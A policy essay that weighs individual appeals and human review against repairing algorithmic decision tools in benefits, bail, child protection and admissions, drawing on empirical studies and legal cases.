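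Real appeal rates can be just as low. Medicare Advantage plans, private health plans for older and disabled Americans, require advance approval for some treatments. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals appealed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives a lower reversal rate of 67% for Medicare Advantage plans, and 47% for Medicaid managed care plans.

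The share of wrong decisions may be lower than four-fifths among the 3.6 million unappealed refusals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and KFF notes that some first requests may have lacked the right documents. But it is hard to believe that nearly all of these refusals were right.

In the invented example, the agency does best by using both remedies, although appeals remove 41 errors before the repair and only 29 after it. If further repairs brought the wrongful denials below about 158, appeals would add more errors than they removed. Appeals would still get some people the benefits they were owed, so it matters whether wrongly denying benefits is as bad as wrongly granting them.

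### Unequal errors and the cost of reviewing

Wrongful denials and wrongful grants often aren't equally harmful. A wrongful denial of food or housing assistance can do far more harm to a family than a wrongful grant does to a public budget. With bail, a wrongful grant can mean that a released defendant hurts someone.

Let *D* be the harm of a wrongful denial, *G* the harm of a wrongful grant, and *k* the cost of one review. Reviewing denials is worthwhile if

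*e* · *c* · *D* > (1 − *e*) · *f* · *G* + *k*

When staff review grants instead of denials, *D* and *G* swap roles, so a reviewer who is good enough to check denials may not be good enough to check grants.

Suppose, in the example above, that a wrongful denial does $5,000 of harm and a wrongful grant does $1,000. Reviewing all 10,000 denials would then prevent $1.5 million of harm and cause $950,000, for a net gain of $550,000. Hearing only the appeals would gain $281,000. Reviewing everyone now looks better, even though it produces many more errors. But if each review costs $100, reviewing everyone loses $450,000, while hearing only the appeals still gains $252,000. The choice of policy can therefore depend on the price of a review and the values assigned to the harms.

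Mass review can save money even when errors are rare, as the US Social Security Administration's disability reviews show. By law, the agency must check at least half of the disability claims that state offices approve, before payments start. Its *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* says that it completed 358,000 reviews in fiscal year 2024, mostly of new approvals. They cost $74 million including later appeals, or roughly $200 each. Reviewers sent about 14,700 cases back to the state offices, which led to about 5,700 reversals. The agency expects about 3,200 of these reversals to stand after appeals and to save $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes, or about $12 for every dollar spent.

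The agency's review works because each lasting reversal saves nearly $290,000, so it can afford to check many correct decisions to find one wrong one, and because its reviewers rarely overturn a correct decision. If they had done so a fifth of the time, there would have been about 70,000 reversals. Sending cases back to the state office probably helps prevent mistaken reversals, since a second office has to agree that something was wrong.

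However, the savings figure counts only government money, not the harm to people who wrongly lose benefits or get them back only after an appeal. The law requires these reviews only for favourable decisions, so they can change a grant to a denial, rightly or wrongly, but can't change a denial to a grant.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

An agency that lacks the resources to review every case can choose which ones to review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies a common design with two cut-offs. The tool accepts cases that score above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one, and sends those in between to a person.

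Sending staff only the less certain cases can help because the break-even ratio is lower for those cases. If the tool's probabilities match actual outcomes, a decision made with 60% confidence is wrong 40% of the time, and a reviewer needs a ratio of only 1.5 to break even. At 97% confidence, the reviewer needs a ratio of about 32. The mediocre reviewer with a ratio of 2.5 would reduce errors in the first group and add many in the second. As an agency sends staff a wider band of cases, the added decisions are increasingly likely to be right already, so each extra review achieves less.

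The cut-offs should also depend on how much money an error would lose. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for software that reads figures from documents. A person should check an item if its chance of being correct is below 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*, where *r* is the chance that it's wrong after the check, *k* is the cost of checking and *L* is the loss from an error. If a check costs $100 and leaves a 10% chance of error, the cut-off is 88% when an error would lose $5,000 and 70% when it would lose $500.

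This assumes that people do equally well on every case, which is doubtful. A tool's result may be uncertain because the evidence is unclear, and then a reviewer may have trouble with the case too. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) argues that when AI models revise their own answers, spotting a doubtful answer is different from predicting that a second look will improve it. For one model on a reading test, revising every answer reduced accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising only selected answers raised it to 86%. But another model, on a test of causal reasoning, went from 56% to 84% by revising everything and gained nothing from selection, which blocked the useful revisions. A careful trial would therefore compare selective review with both reviewing everything and reviewing nothing.

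#### Confident errors

Targeting review by uncertainty has a more basic weakness, because nobody checks the decisions the tool gets confidently wrong. *Sem-Detect* (2026), a system for detecting AI-written peer reviews of scientific papers, has fairly informative scores. Its confidence averages 0.91 when it is right and 0.72 when it is wrong. If cases below 0.80 go to a human reviewer, the system still decides the other 79% and gets 5.3% of those wrong, which leaves about 42 unreviewed errors in every 1,000 cases.

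In public services, a tool's confidence may not be linked to its accuracy. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how to check AI used in public services, notes that producing a confidence score is different from producing one that helps to predict failures. A tool computes its score from the data it has, so a wrong record or a missing fax may not lower the score. When MiDAS spread someone's wages over 13 weeks, the division involved no uncertainty. Catherine Taylor's background check contained several convictions, and a tool could have assigned high confidence to its assessment of someone with that record.

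Agencies can partly make up for this by having staff check a random sample of the decisions the tool was confident about, which would also let them estimate *e*. Appeals help too, because the people affected can point reviewers to errors that wouldn't show up in the tool's scores. Taylor, for example, knew that the convictions weren't hers, whatever score a tool would have given her.

### Saving overrides for the cases that matter most

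Officials may also have a limited number of overrides. A caseworker who wants to give a family a better placement needs a vacancy, and managers may limit how often caseworkers depart from the recommended result. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how an official should use *K* overrides over *T* decisions.

In one model, the default rule gives each place to the neediest household. Sometimes a different household would benefit more, and the official can use an override to give it the place instead. The official should do this only if the extra benefit is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later.

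An official with two decisions to go and one override left should use it now only if the gain exceeds the average gain they can expect from saving it for the last decision. Suppose the default is already the best choice half the time, and an override gains 10 points on average the other half. Saving the override is then worth 5 points, so the official should use it now for a gain of 6 but not for a gain of 4. Having more overrides left lowers this threshold.

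Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of distributions, multiplying all the gains by the same amount doesn't change how often the official should override. That frequency depends on the shape of the distribution. If most gains are modest but a few are enormous, as when a placement gets someone away from immediate danger, the official should be patient. If the gains are all fairly similar, the official should use overrides early and routinely, because there is little point in waiting.

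The researchers compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there used their own judgment and had no formula to override, so the researchers trained a small decision tree to predict the usual placement for each household and counted deviations from its predictions as overrides. When more people had recently left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to override a predicted placement there and send the household to an emergency shelter instead. The odds of this were 19% lower with a typical increase in the number of people leaving. Overrides of all kinds were more common on Mondays, with 24% higher odds than from Tuesday to Friday.

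The vacancy pattern fits the model, but it would also fit almost any theory in which officials respond to scarcity. Pokharel and colleagues say that a backlog of harder cases from the weekend could explain the Monday pattern. The records also don't show how much each household gained, so they can't show whether the overrides were good.

The model's biggest omission for the choice between repair and review is mistaken overrides. In the model, the official always sees the true gain and never makes things worse, which amounts to setting *f* to zero. Real officials will sometimes misjudge, and if they save their overrides for the cases that look most valuable, they may pick some whose value they have badly overestimated.

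### AI flags for food-benefit errors

A tool can point a reviewer to a specific possible mistake instead of telling them which cases are risky. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food.

States have a strong financial reason to reduce payment errors in SNAP, the US food benefit programme. The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits. Under a 2025 law, from October 2027 a state with a rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of its benefit costs, which the federal government previously covered in full. The US Department of Agriculture, which is responsible for the programme, put the national rate at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025 (USDA, 2026).

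The simulation compares three ways for experienced staff to check cases before benefits go out. In the first, cases are ranked by a statistical risk score, and staff search chosen parts of each file, such as earned income. In the second, AI flags specific discrepancies for staff to check, such as a wage that doesn't match the pay stub. The third combines the two. Staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

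Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would point to real errors. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and fixes a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a file without a flag takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. State auditors found the errors in real cases from fiscal year 2024.

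In these data, 27 jurisdictions began at or above 6%. The combined method brought 26 of them below that level, risk scores alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. Where the first two methods both succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time as the combined method. Flags alone fell short in Massachusetts because the AI didn't flag enough errors. AI can't flag income from a job that an applicant never mentioned, but a risk score may lead someone to ask about it.

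The factor of seven depends partly on the assumption that checking a flag is quicker and more successful than an ordinary search. It drops to 2.8 if ordinary searches succeed 80% of the time, and to 4.2 if each flag takes ten minutes. The combined method still costs less in most places under every assumption Chohlas-Wood tried. But the simulation didn't use an actual AI system, so it is unknown whether one could produce flags this good.

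The simulation also assumes that a false flag wastes five minutes but never leads a reviewer to change a correct payment. This assumption matters less when most flags are real errors. Out of 100 flags, 80 would be real, and reviewers would fix 64 of those errors. Even if they wrongly accepted all 20 false flags, they would remove far more errors than they added. If only 20 of the flags were real, reviewers would fix 16 errors, and wrongly accepting more than a fifth of the 80 false flags would add more errors than that.

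These results leave out people whom the state wrongly refuses, because the payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits. *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, from FNS, the agency that runs the programme, measures those errors separately and reports that 17% of decisions to deny, end or suspend benefits were wrong in fiscal year 2023. A reviewer checking those decisions at random would need a ratio of about 5 to reduce the total number of errors. The new penalties depend only on payment errors, so they give states no financial reason to pay for that review.

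## How well do human reviewers do in practice?

To apply the break-even rule, an agency must know how often its reviewers correct wrong decisions and how often they overturn right ones. Some of the best evidence comes from American bail courts, where judges decide whom to release before trial and can overrule a tool that scores each defendant's risk.

### Bail judges who overruled a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city, which 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool added up points for facts such as age and past convictions to predict whether a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest. It recommended detaining the riskiest 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of those people anyway, and they detained 12% of the people whom the tool would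 have released. (Detention here includes setting bail that the defendant didn't pay.)

These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Judges may also overrule the tool simply because they want to release more or fewer people than its designers did. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. If the judge's own choices led to more misconduct than that, the judge had done worse than the tool at choosing whom to release.

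Some of the tool's 85% would be people the judge detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They could do this because the court's shifts assigned judges to defendants more or less at random, so judges working similar shifts saw a similar mix of people. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% if judges released everyone. The researchers then did the same for defendants below each risk score to estimate the tool's misconduct rate at every release rate. Without random assignment, the same data would have been consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the tool.

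The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and that discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 69% did worse than if they had picked people at random, though this estimate is less precise. The defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released, which implies that the people judges jailed were less risky on average than the people they released. When the benchmark was a more advanced machine-learning model, 95% of the judges did worse.

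The other 10% of judges beat the city's tool. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% figures in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* later published.

The study's averages imply that about 71% of the people whom judges released against the tool's advice neither missed court nor faced a new arrest. Detaining the whole group would have jailed them too, so the judges' results don't mean that most individual overrides were mistakes. The judges did poorly at choosing whom to release, given how many people they released overall.

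This result is consistent with earlier research. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Meehl also described when a formula should be ignored. It may predict that someone will go to the cinema on Friday, but a reviewer who knows that the person has just broken a leg should disregard the prediction. The probation officers who made risk scores less accurate by overriding them seem to have treated too many cases as exceptions of this kind.

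Sentencing disparities grew after *United States v. Booker*, the 2005 ruling on the federal guidelines, but they add little evidence about how well human reviewers do because they don't measure error.

### What the better judges did differently

The better and worse judges in the bail study overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked much the same in the data the tool used. They seem to have differed in how they used other information, including the details of the charges, the address, any phone number, and a pretrial officer's notes on matters such as mental illness in each defendant's report.

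The worse judges were much less likely than the better ones to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, even though such charges predicted misconduct. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money when they set bail, while the worse ones reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race.

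Angelova and colleagues also built a model that predicted what each group of judges would do, using only the information available to the tool. The better judges outperformed their model, so they were probably making good use of information the tool lacked. The worse judges did worse than their model, which means they would have made better decisions by sticking to their usual habits and ignoring whatever else they noticed.

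After the worse judges handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases.

Years of experience made no detectable difference to whether someone was in the better group of judges, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. Performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half fairly well, although the estimates for individual judges are too noisy for a court to rank its judges reliably.

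The judges in this study generally decided from the written report, before they had spoken to the defendant or the lawyers. They then announced the decision by video at a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked no questions. The study therefore measures how well judges second-guess a score from a written report, and provides little evidence about whether listening to the defendant would have helped.

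### Scores that barely change decisions

Studies of other courts have found less dramatic results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that the scores have so far had, at most, modest effects on bail and sentencing. The first randomised trial in a real courtroom covered 1,891 cases, with a risk score provided in some and withheld in others. Decisions made with the score matched its recommendation 70% of the time, but had about the same error rates as decisions made without it. The trial evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*.

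The same line of research found that following the tool's recommendations alone would have produced more errors than unaided human decisions, in particular by imposing cash bail on more people who didn't need it. So the bail study from the mid-Atlantic city shows only that most of those judges were worse than that tool. In another court, the human may be the better predictor.

Some departures from a score are made for reasons other than prediction. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges sentencing people for felonies gave young defendants lenient sentences despite their high risk scores. This looks like an error if the only aim is to prevent crime, but many people think youth is a reason for mercy. The mid-Atlantic study mostly avoids this problem because the law there let bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Few welfare or employment decisions have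 such a narrow purpose, so it is much harder to say whether an override was right.

#### An experiment with arbitrary scores

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether a tool's arbitrary features affect the decisions people make with it. Working with a selective US university during its 2022 admissions cycle, they trained two models to predict who would get in, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores from 1 to 10 to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

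Among applicants with two different scores, about 4.4% got in when officers saw the higher one and about 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result held among only those applicants with a top score from at least one model. Lee and colleagues conclude that arbitrary differences between the models had little effect on admissions.

That is reassuring, but admission was so rare that the experiment could have missed a fairly large relative effect. The data rule out increases of more than about one percentage point, but one extra point would raise an applicant's 4% chance of admission by a quarter.

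The experiment also doesn't show that the officers judged well, since there is no correct list of who deserved a place. They may have ignored the scores, or used them but disregarded small differences. If they ignored the scores, the model's quirks didn't affect applicants, but a more accurate model wouldn't have improved the decisions. Repairing a tool can help only if the people who make the final decisions pay some attention to it.

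### Workers who improved on a tool

Child-protection workers seem to have been more successful at combining their own knowledge with a tool's predictions. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, the local agency has to decide quickly whether to send an investigator. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children in one US county. Teams of about five workers discussed each report. For a random set of families, the team could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years.

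Children whose cases came with a score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families as before. The workers had got better at choosing between cases in ways other than simply sending investigators to the children with the highest scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when the team had no score.

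The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the team's notes mentioned uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. When workers had the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody, and whether a problem was new. The workers also knew what the caller had just reported, information the tool did not have.

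The trial compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't, so its main result is that the tool helped the workers. Testing whether the workers improved on the tool's decisions would have required letting the tool decide some cases alone, which was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated that comparison from their data and found that workers with the tool would probably have done better than the tool alone. This evidence is weaker than the trial's, but it bears more directly on whether to keep a person involved.

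This may be partly because the tool predicted foster placement, whereas the workers had to decide which children an investigation would help. A family that the agency already knows well might get a high score but gain little from another visit. When a tool predicts something slightly different from what matters, a person who understands the difference can improve on it without predicting any better.

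Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues had reported a similar finding from a child-abuse hotline in 2020. Call screeners were less likely to follow a tool's recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners couldn't have known which scores were wrong, so they must have been responding to something else in the case.

### Why reviewers fail, and what helps them

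Some reviewers accept a tool's results too readily, a tendency researchers call automation bias. They may miss a problem because the tool raised no alarm, or follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, gives the example of London police using live facial recognition, who judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

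Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign of this in the courts, where judges often overrule risk scores. But recommendations can still influence judges. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the personal consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on the tool's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime. The university's scores came with no recommendation, which might be one reason they had so little effect.

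Reviewers can also override a tool selectively. In an earlier study of Kentucky, Albright found that judges overrode the default recommendation to set harsher bail more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. In an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, people monitoring a tool were less likely to step in when its recommendation was among the least accurate.

For this reason, an override rate is a poor measure of how well review works. Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with a tool as a sign of rubber-stamping. A reviewer could pass that test by overriding the tool at random. The bail judges, who overrode the tool in 18% of cases, would pass it easily.

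Other reviewers never get a fair chance to catch an error. They may have only a few minutes per case, see only the data the tool has already used, or lack the authority to depart from the tool's rules. Michigan's staff had some of these problems when they decided fraud cases using the same logic trees that MiDAS used.

Agencies often buy a tool because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to catch its bad predictions. Green points out that this can be harder than making the prediction. The difficulty mostly disappears if the reviewer has information that the tool lacks. For example, a reviewer who sees that someone's leg is in a plaster cast can correct a formula's prediction that the person will go to the cinema, even if the formula is usually better at predicting cinema visits.

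Independent information probably helps most, provided it is relevant. The bail judges all had extra information, but most used it badly. An agency could tell its reviewers which additional facts have predicted outcomes in past cases and which only seem important.

Feedback should help too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants in laboratory studies were considerably worse at predicting reoffending when they weren't told immediately whether they had been right. Officials rarely get such feedback. A bail judge never finds out what a detained person would have done, and may hear only about a single frightening case. Sending reviewers the results of a representative sample of their own overrides would give them better evidence to learn from.

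Green mentions evidence that people do better if they write down their own view before seeing the tool's result. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In several experiments, explanations of how the tool reached its result led people to trust the tool more even when it was wrong. Reviewers can't correct anything unless they can override the tool, but the bail judges had complete freedom to do so, and most of them made decisions worse by using it.

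### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, legislative proposals and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that most of them assume people can provide this oversight effectively. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment when the tool produces a particular result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score.

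Requiring human oversight that doesn't work can do harm, because an agency can cite the reviewer to justify using a tool it should have fixed or rejected. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a warning about them and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

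Green thinks it is circular to defend the use of a score on the grounds that judges are free to ignore it. If the score is never allowed to change a sentence, there is no point in using it. If it is allowed to, the court still has to decide whether it is good enough for that.

Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who chose a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the city's police chief all blamed the people who had investigated the case. The chief had separately admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had done poor work, but they hadn't chosen the system. Green would hold the leaders who bought it responsible.

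#### Institutional oversight

Green's alternative would require an agency to show in writing, before it starts using a tool, that the use shouldn't be banned outright, that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, and that the tool is accurate, fair and open to inspection. If the plan depends on human reviewers, the agency would also need experiments showing that people can catch that tool's errors. These could start with lay volunteers and move on to the staff who would do the reviews.

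The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would approve or reject it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which requires city departments to submit a public report and get the council's approval. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how its staff use the tool, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

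Green would vary the human's role by case. For decisions that need little discretion, Green would let a trustworthy tool decide mostly or entirely on its own, and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. This is close to Huq's position. But Green would leave a decision entirely to people if it needs a lot of discretion and the tool is unreliable. Green would also give the public a veto, which is a bigger role than Huq gives them.

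A process like this might well have stopped MiDAS. Even a modest trial would probably have shown that the program was treating people as frauds if they hadn't replied to a questionnaire. It would also have forced someone to explain how a program that couldn't test for intent would apply a law that required intent.

Green's default is less convincing. When there is no evidence on how well people decide with a tool, Green would mostly leave the decision to people alone. But people haven't passed a test of how well they decide alone either, and most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges would have failed one. It would be more consistent to require the same evidence for every option, including the existing human process, and choose whichever does best.

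Green's view of the evidence also needs some updating. In 2022 Green could say that the vast majority of research found people unable to oversee algorithms reliably. The child-protection trial is the sort of test Green asks for, and its results were good. But success in one county doesn't show that reviewers elsewhere will do as well, and Green would still have each agency test its own arrangement.

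### How far this evidence applies to appeals

Most of this research is about people who see a tool's output as a routine part of every decision. An appeal is different because someone has complained that a particular result is wrong. Green also rejects a right to human intervention after the decision, arguing that many people won't know how to ask for it, the correction may come too late, and reviewers tend to override badly.

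Michigan's experience shows that the worries about delay and access are well founded. The claim that reviewers make bad decisions when they override a tool is weaker for appeals, because it relies on studies of a different task. A bail judge who overrules a score makes another prediction from much the same file. In an appeal, the reviewer may instead learn what Meehl called a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the tool did not take into account, such as Catherine Taylor's missing tattoo.

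The bail evidence applies better to appeals that offer no new fact anyone can check. Suppose a defendant asks a judge to ignore a high risk score and promises to stay out of trouble. The judge again has to predict what the defendant will do, and meeting the defendant could make that prediction less accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count demeanour among the irrelevant cues that can mislead judges, and at a hearing the judge sees the defendant's demeanour as well as the evidence. Someone who is nervous or speaks poor English might do worse in person than on paper.

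The child-protection trial isn't conclusive evidence for appeals either, because the workers' fresh information came from whoever had reported the family. The family took no part in the decision, and if the team chose not to investigate, the parents often never learned that anyone had reported them.

A trial of appeals themselves would be more informative. An agency could randomly assign some appeals to reviewers who see only the file and the new documents, and others to reviewers who also hear from the person. If independent investigators then established the facts, comparing the two groups' error rates would show how much hearing from the person helps beyond a second look at the case.

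## What can individual appeals do that repairing the tool cannot?

Most American proposals for regulating AI address whole systems, through audits or risk assessments that don't depend on anyone complaining. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that people should also have a right to challenge individual decisions about them. Because they propose this right as an addition to regulation, they don't have to show that appeals work better than repairs, only that appeals do something useful that repairs can't.

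Kaminski and Urban model their proposal on due process, the constitutional principle that the government must give people notice and a chance to respond when it takes something away from them. They would extend a version of it to private companies, which decide who gets a loan or a job.

### What a right to contest involves

Contesting a decision takes several steps, and a failure at any of them can end the challenge. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) lists the steps, following earlier work by Lyons and colleagues. The organisation must tell people that it has made a decision and that they can challenge it. It must also explain the decision and give them a way to file a challenge, which someone must then review. Michigan's process failed at the first step for claimants who learned of a fraud finding only when a tax refund disappeared. The paper also argues that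 the organisation should have to prove its decision was right, which makes sense because it usually holds the records.

Kaminski and Urban expect contestation to correct errors, make decisions fairer and more consistent, and give people more reason to accept the system as legitimate. They describe four models for a right to contest decisions, based on two choices lawmakers face. The first is how much of the procedure to specify in advance. A "contestation rule" sets out the notice, the deadlines and the form of a complaint, while a "contestation standard" establishes only that people can contest and leaves the details to whoever runs the process. The second choice is whether to give people only a procedure or also substantive grounds on which they can win.

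American law on disputed credit card charges sets out detailed procedures and defines what counts as a billing error. The European Union's right to contest automated decisions is much less specific about both the procedure and what counts as an error.

A detailed rule is probably better for someone without a lawyer, who can more easily point to a missed deadline than argue about what a fair process requires. It matters even more that claimants can challenge the substance of a decision, because if they could challenge only the procedure, a Michigan reviewer could follow every step correctly and still uphold a finding based on wage averaging.

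### Faults that nobody was looking for

Appeals can reveal problems that an audit misses, because auditors measure only what someone thought to measure. People who appeal start from a result that looks wrong to them, and sometimes the cause is something nobody had thought to check.

One person's challenge to a tool can lead to a remedy for everyone. New York's Medical Examiner's Office used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to interpret complex mixtures of DNA, and it kept the code secret. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *System Errors and Due Process*, a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the code after a defendant objected. Outside experts found serious flaws in it, and the office stopped using the program.

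Auditors could have found the same flaws if they had access to the code, but the office had refused to disclose it. The post also argues that even large, well-resourced agencies have little incentive to audit themselves. Someone facing prison has a very strong incentive to find flaws in the evidence. In a criminal case, a court can also order disclosure, so the example is less encouraging for someone with a benefits claim and no lawyer.

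Appeals can also bring in facts that no database contains. An agency cannot repair its tool to use such facts until it knows that they matter, and the person affected is often the first to know this.

### People whom the rule doesn't fit

Some wrong decisions would remain even if the data were correct and the designers had been careful. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a computer science department that admits graduate students based only on their undergraduate subject and grades. It may reject a well-qualified applicant who studied something else and then gained relevant experience at work. The tool can't distinguish this person from applicants without such experience.

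A tool may make errors because it lacks a relevant fact, because its training data contain too few people like the applicant, or because its model is too simple to capture the pattern. It may also do badly in a country other than the one it was trained in. Designers can fix any of these problems once they find it, but they can't remove every exception. To identify all the exceptions in advance, they would need to know the right decisions already, and then they wouldn't need the tool.

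Cen and Raghavan argue that a decision-maker shouldn't assume that a rule suits a particular person, even if the rule is accurate. The decision-maker should first check whether the person is an exception, and check more carefully when the possible harm is greater. A quick look is enough for a trivial decision. When the risk of harm is high, the decision-maker should treat the person as an exception unless sufficiently confident otherwise. To judge whether a tool respects this right to be an exception, Cen and Raghavan ask how closely its rule fits the individual, how uncertain the result is, and how much harm it could do.

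There is a precedent in criminal law. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime before sentencing someone to death.

Automation makes the problem more pressing. If one human recruiter undervalues an unusual résumé, another may like it. But if many employers use the same hiring tool, it can reject the same applicant at all of them.

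This right differs slightly from a right to appeal because the decision-maker has a duty before causing any harm, and the person doesn't have to prove that the tool made a mistake. A better tool could help satisfy the right, for instance by using more information about each person or flagging uncertain cases. But the admissions tool couldn't flag the applicant with work experience, because its data omit that experience. The department would have to ask applicants whether it had missed anything, or let them say so afterwards. Repair alone therefore can't fully satisfy this right when the data lack a rare but important fact.

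Officials who treat too many people as exceptions make worse decisions, as most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study seem to have done. The argument for presuming that someone is an exception is also weaker when other people bear the risk. Presuming that a dangerous defendant is an exception protects the defendant but may expose others to violence. With a food or housing benefit, a wrong presumption usually costs money.

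### Mashaw's case against relying on hearings

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their benefits. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues write in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the ruling rested on the assumption that agencies would decide more accurately if people had the sort of procedural rights they have in court. Jerry Mashaw, a law professor, challenged that assumption in "The Management Side of Due Process" (1974), arguing that fair hearings couldn't secure accuracy and that agencies needed a system of quality assurance.

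Hearings might fall short partly because an agency holds one only when someone asks for it. Nobody appeals a wrongful grant, and many people don't appeal wrongful denials either. Even when a claimant wins, the result may change nothing outside that file, so the official who misread one form can misread the next one the same way.

Quality assurance instead starts with all of an agency's decisions. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended in *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) that agencies develop ways to measure the accuracy, timeliness and fairness of their decisions, and then evaluate them continuously. Specialists might redo a random sample of cases, including ones in which the agency granted benefits, and trace each error to its cause. The agency could then change its rules or retrain its staff. Huq's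 proposal for regular audits of algorithmic tools descends from this idea.

Half a century later, the evidence supports Mashaw's doubts about hearings. Federal agencies now decide more cases than all the federal courts combined, many of them with court-like procedures. Ames and colleagues conclude that the agencies have struggled to reach adequate accuracy.

But quality assurance can fail too. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, randomly selected draft decisions for a team of expert lawyers to check. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision. Because the selection was random, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) could compare the checked cases with the rest. Using nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016, they found that the checks had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

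The board's internal records suggest why. Ho and colleagues found that meeting the board's performance measure for "accuracy" conflicted with correcting errors. Each error the lawyers caught presumably made the board's record look worse. Ames and colleagues argue that the board used the programme to reassure Congress and other overseers that its decisions were accurate.

This was one programme at one agency. The Social Security Administration's checks on new disability awards do catch errors, and they save the agency money, which gives it a reason to look. Veterans could appeal the veterans' board's decisions to an outside court, and the court's reversals gave the researchers a measure of quality that the board didn't control. This allowed them to see that the board's checks had failed. Without appeals, the board's accuracy figures would have been much harder to challenge.

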